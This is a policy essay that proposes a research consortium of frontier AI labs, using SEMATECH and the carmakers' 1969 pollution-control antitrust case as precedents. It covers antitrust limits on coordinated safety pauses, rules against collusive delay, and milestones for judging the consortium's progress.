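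GCA's failure suggests that labs should promise to buy secure equipment before a supplier spends heavily on developing it. In a hypothetical case, a supplier would have to spend $60 million to develop a tamper-resistant server and would earn $10,000 on each one. It would need to sell 6,000 to recover its costs. If four labs each promised to buy 2,000 once the server passed agreed tests, the supplier could go ahead. If only one lab signed, the consortium would learn that its members did not want the server enough to pay for it. SEMATECH could have used the same approach with GCA's steppers.

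Independent evaluators also resemble the old equipment suppliers. They are small compared with their customers, their methods can be used by several labs, and they need access to models to find out where their tests fail. But a chip maker wanted a machine to work, whereas a lab may prefer an evaluator that finds nothing wrong. Members should therefore pay evaluators through the consortium, and no lab should be able to end an evaluator's funding on its own.

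### Where the labs' position differs

| Condition | American chip makers in 1987 | Frontier AI labs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading competitors | Fourteen early SEMATECH members and many smaller companies | About half a dozen |
| Pace of change | A new manufacturing generation about every three years | New models every few months |
| Main secrets | Processes tied to machines and factories | Methods that researchers can take with them |
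| Common threat | Japanese companies taking their customers | Accidents and misuse, with disagreement about China |
| Purpose of cooperation | Faster progress | Partly to slow progress |

Few companies do frontier AI research, so a consortium of four labs could include most of the field. In guidelines published in 2000, the American antitrust agencies said they would normally not challenge joint research if at least three independent efforts could substitute for it. If four of six labs joined, only two would remain outside. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and Felstead doubts that the three-effort threshold would have helped frontier labs anyway.

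The consortium can reduce the danger by letting members continue their own safety research and by admitting any lab that accepts the same terms. It should also have a written contract. Felstead points out that the law guarantees rule-of-reason review to people who make or carry out a contract for a joint venture, so informal talks may have less protection than a formal consortium.

SEMATECH could plan several years ahead because its members broadly agreed on when the next generation of chips would arrive. AI labs can't assume that a test designed for today's models will still be difficult in two years, so the consortium should fund methods for producing new tests quickly and review its agenda every six months. Assignees might stay for one year instead of two, with overlapping terms. They would have less time to build trust, but would return to their labs before losing touch with the current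 models there.

**Secrets in people's heads.** A chip maker that learned a rival's process still needed the right machines and months of adjustment to use it. An AI researcher may be able to explain a valuable training method in one conversation, and another lab may try it within days. Labs also compete for the few people who have this knowledge. Felstead cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple with a pay package worth more than $200 million. That is as much as the consortium would receive from all its members in a year, although such packages usually cover several years.

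SEMATECH reimbursed its members for the salaries of employees they sent to work there, which would be impractical with AI researchers' salaries. AI labs should pay the employees they send, and should choose people who work on evaluation, security or interpretability rather than those who design the next training run. If joint experiments use openly available models, nobody has to describe their own company's models. Relying on permanent staff would protect secrets better, but MCC's results often went unused because too few people moved between the consortium and its members.

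The leading American AI labs have no common foreign rival. They are not losing their home market to Chinese companies, and each has more immediate reason to worry about the others. Competition with China could still win support in Congress for a consortium, as the threat from Japan did. Frazier presents his consortium as a way to keep pace with geopolitical rivals, and the White House does not want to lose America's lead over China. But a consortium founded to defeat China would make it harder for governments to cooperate with China on some dangers, as Amodei wants them to.

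Fear of accidents may unite the labs better. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggests in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, that the industry could judge success as airlines do, by being on time and not crashing. Airlines compete for passengers but all suffer when people become afraid to fly. The comparison is imperfect because customers might switch from the AI company that had the accident to one that did not.

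Countries have sometimes shared safety technology even with an enemy. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Both sides benefited, and the designs revealed little about the weapons. An AI consortium should likewise be able to share a safety method with foreign labs when doing so reduces the danger to everyone, so SEMATECH's refusal to admit NEC is a poor model for this part of the consortium's work.

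### The carmakers' joint research

Joint research can also help companies avoid doing something expensive. American carmakers agreed in 1953 to study pollution and its control together, according to The Pop History Dig, a history website. In 1955 they also agreed to share patents on pollution-control devices. The federal government encouraged their cooperation, but in 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of using the cooperation to hold the technology back.

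Time magazine's report of the lawsuit described three main accusations:

- The companies could have installed a device that returned unburned fuel to the engine a year earlier than they did, but agreed to wait. It cost the buyer only $5 to $10 and became standard on 1963 models.
- Executives said that putting new exhaust controls on all 1966 models was technologically impossible. The companies then did it, allegedly only because outsiders had developed similar devices.
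- They used their patent agreement to limit what they would pay outside inventors.

The companies denied all this. Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want.

No court decided who was right. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recorded in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) that a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without bringing criminal charges, and that after eight months of negotiation the companies accepted a court order without admitting liability. States, cities and others tried to join the case because a judgment against the companies would have helped them claim treble damages. The court refused, but allowed them to seek the grand jury's evidence. In later private lawsuits, considered in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs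 conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue.

The case shows what the government may challenge, but not how much the joint programme slowed pollution control. Few improvements reached new cars between 1953 and 1969, but the carmakers might have moved slowly even without cooperating, since the controls added to their costs.

AI labs may face the same temptation. Suppose that a system for monitoring a model's behaviour adds 5% to the cost of running the model. The first lab to install it must raise prices or accept a lower profit, so the labs might all prefer to agree that none will install it until the others are ready. They could call this a common safety standard, but in practice it would limit how careful any lab could be, because each would have to wait for the least careful one.

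A joint pause in training is different because the labs would be delaying a dangerous product, not a safeguard. But labs could reach either kind of agreement in the same meetings, and outsiders may find the two hard to tell apart, particularly when the labs also save money by waiting.

### Rules that answer the carmakers' case

The court's revised order, *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), explicitly allowed lawful joint research but prohibited or supervised several agreements that could turn research into a means of delay. An AI consortium could adapt these rules for its founding contract.

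| Danger | The carmakers' rule | A rule for AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Members wait for one another | No agreements to delay devices or limit individual decisions about installation dates | Each lab may adopt a safeguard early or exceed a standard |
| Regulators hear only one view | No agreements against filing individual statements | Each lab may give regulators its own evidence |
| Members hide results | Companies must file agreements that restrict publicity with the Antitrust Division | The consortium publishes safety results unless publication would be dangerous, and files any secrecy agreement |
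| Outsiders cannot compete | Companies must license certain older patents free of charge, and file agreements to assess outsiders' patents jointly | Non-members get free licences for safety methods, and each lab decides for itself whether to buy an outsider's tool |

The original order was stricter and also banned the carmakers from exchanging confidential information about their pollution controls, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). A similar ban would make an AI safety consortium almost useless, but the original one protected competition to find the best device. The consortium should therefore fund at least two approaches to an important problem when it can afford to.

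Each project also needs a deadline, because the carmakers' programme had none. If the members have not agreed on a result by then, the researchers should be free to publish what they have, apart from details that would help an attacker. The 1982 order expired after five years, and it would be sensible for outsiders to review an AI consortium's rules after the same period.

These measures still leave open what should happen when research reveals a serious danger. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange it:

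| Arrangement | How the pause happens | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides alone | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Labs promise one another to pause | High, because courts may treat it as an agreement to restrict output |
| Shared auditor | Each lab promises the same auditor to pause if any lab's model fails | Considerable, although an independent auditor and objective tests would help the labs' defence |
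| Legal requirement | The government orders a pause | None for obeying the order |

Without a new law, the consortium should run the test, tell its members and the government about the danger at the same time, and leave each lab to decide what to do. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that even the people suing over the alleged slowdown do not object to labs slowing down individually. But a lab that pauses alone may lose customers to one that carries on. In July 2026, senior employees of several labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

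Felstead proposes amending the cooperative research law to allow pauses that address a specific danger, last for a limited time and remain open to review. That is more defensible than a general exemption, but the labs should not plan on getting either soon. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, and that the administration criticized the request.

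### How to tell within two years

Starting an organisation is weak evidence of progress. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about AI by setting up new bodies. The members should therefore record what they are doing before the consortium begins, including how long each lab takes to fix a known weakness and how much it spends on tests that others have already developed.

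Outsiders already have a rough baseline for the labs' safety plans. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller plans, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Observers could then check whether consortium members fill those gaps faster than other labs. More careful labs might be more likely to join, so the comparison should measure each lab's progress from its own earlier record.

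The following targets are suggestions, but an outsider could check most of them:

| Time | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | At least four labs have signed contracts for several years of dues | Members have issued a joint statement but promised little money |
| 12 months | Assignees fill about half the technical posts, and each lab has a named team to receive results | Labs have sent people they could easily spare |
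| 18 months | At least three labs have used the same new test before releasing a model | The consortium counts reports and meetings |
| 24 months | Two labs can show that a shared result changed a safeguard or a release decision | Members praise the research but cannot name a use for it |

The labs might exaggerate how much they use the results, just as chip companies had reason to exaggerate SEMATECH's savings. Outside evaluators with access to a lab could check whether it had run a shared test and what it did after a bad result. Anthropic has promised to give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Associated Press.

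By the end of its second year, the consortium should also have stopped at least one failing project. SEMATECH cut many of its projects in the early 1990s, while MCC kept writing chip-design tools in a language that no member adopted. If an AI consortium never stops a project, its members may be protecting their favourites.

The timing of new safeguards would best indicate whether the labs were repeating what the carmakers allegedly did. If one member installs a costly protection months before the others, the consortium has left its members free to compete on safety. Regulators should request the consortium's meeting minutes if every lab introduces the same protection in the same week, long after the research was ready.
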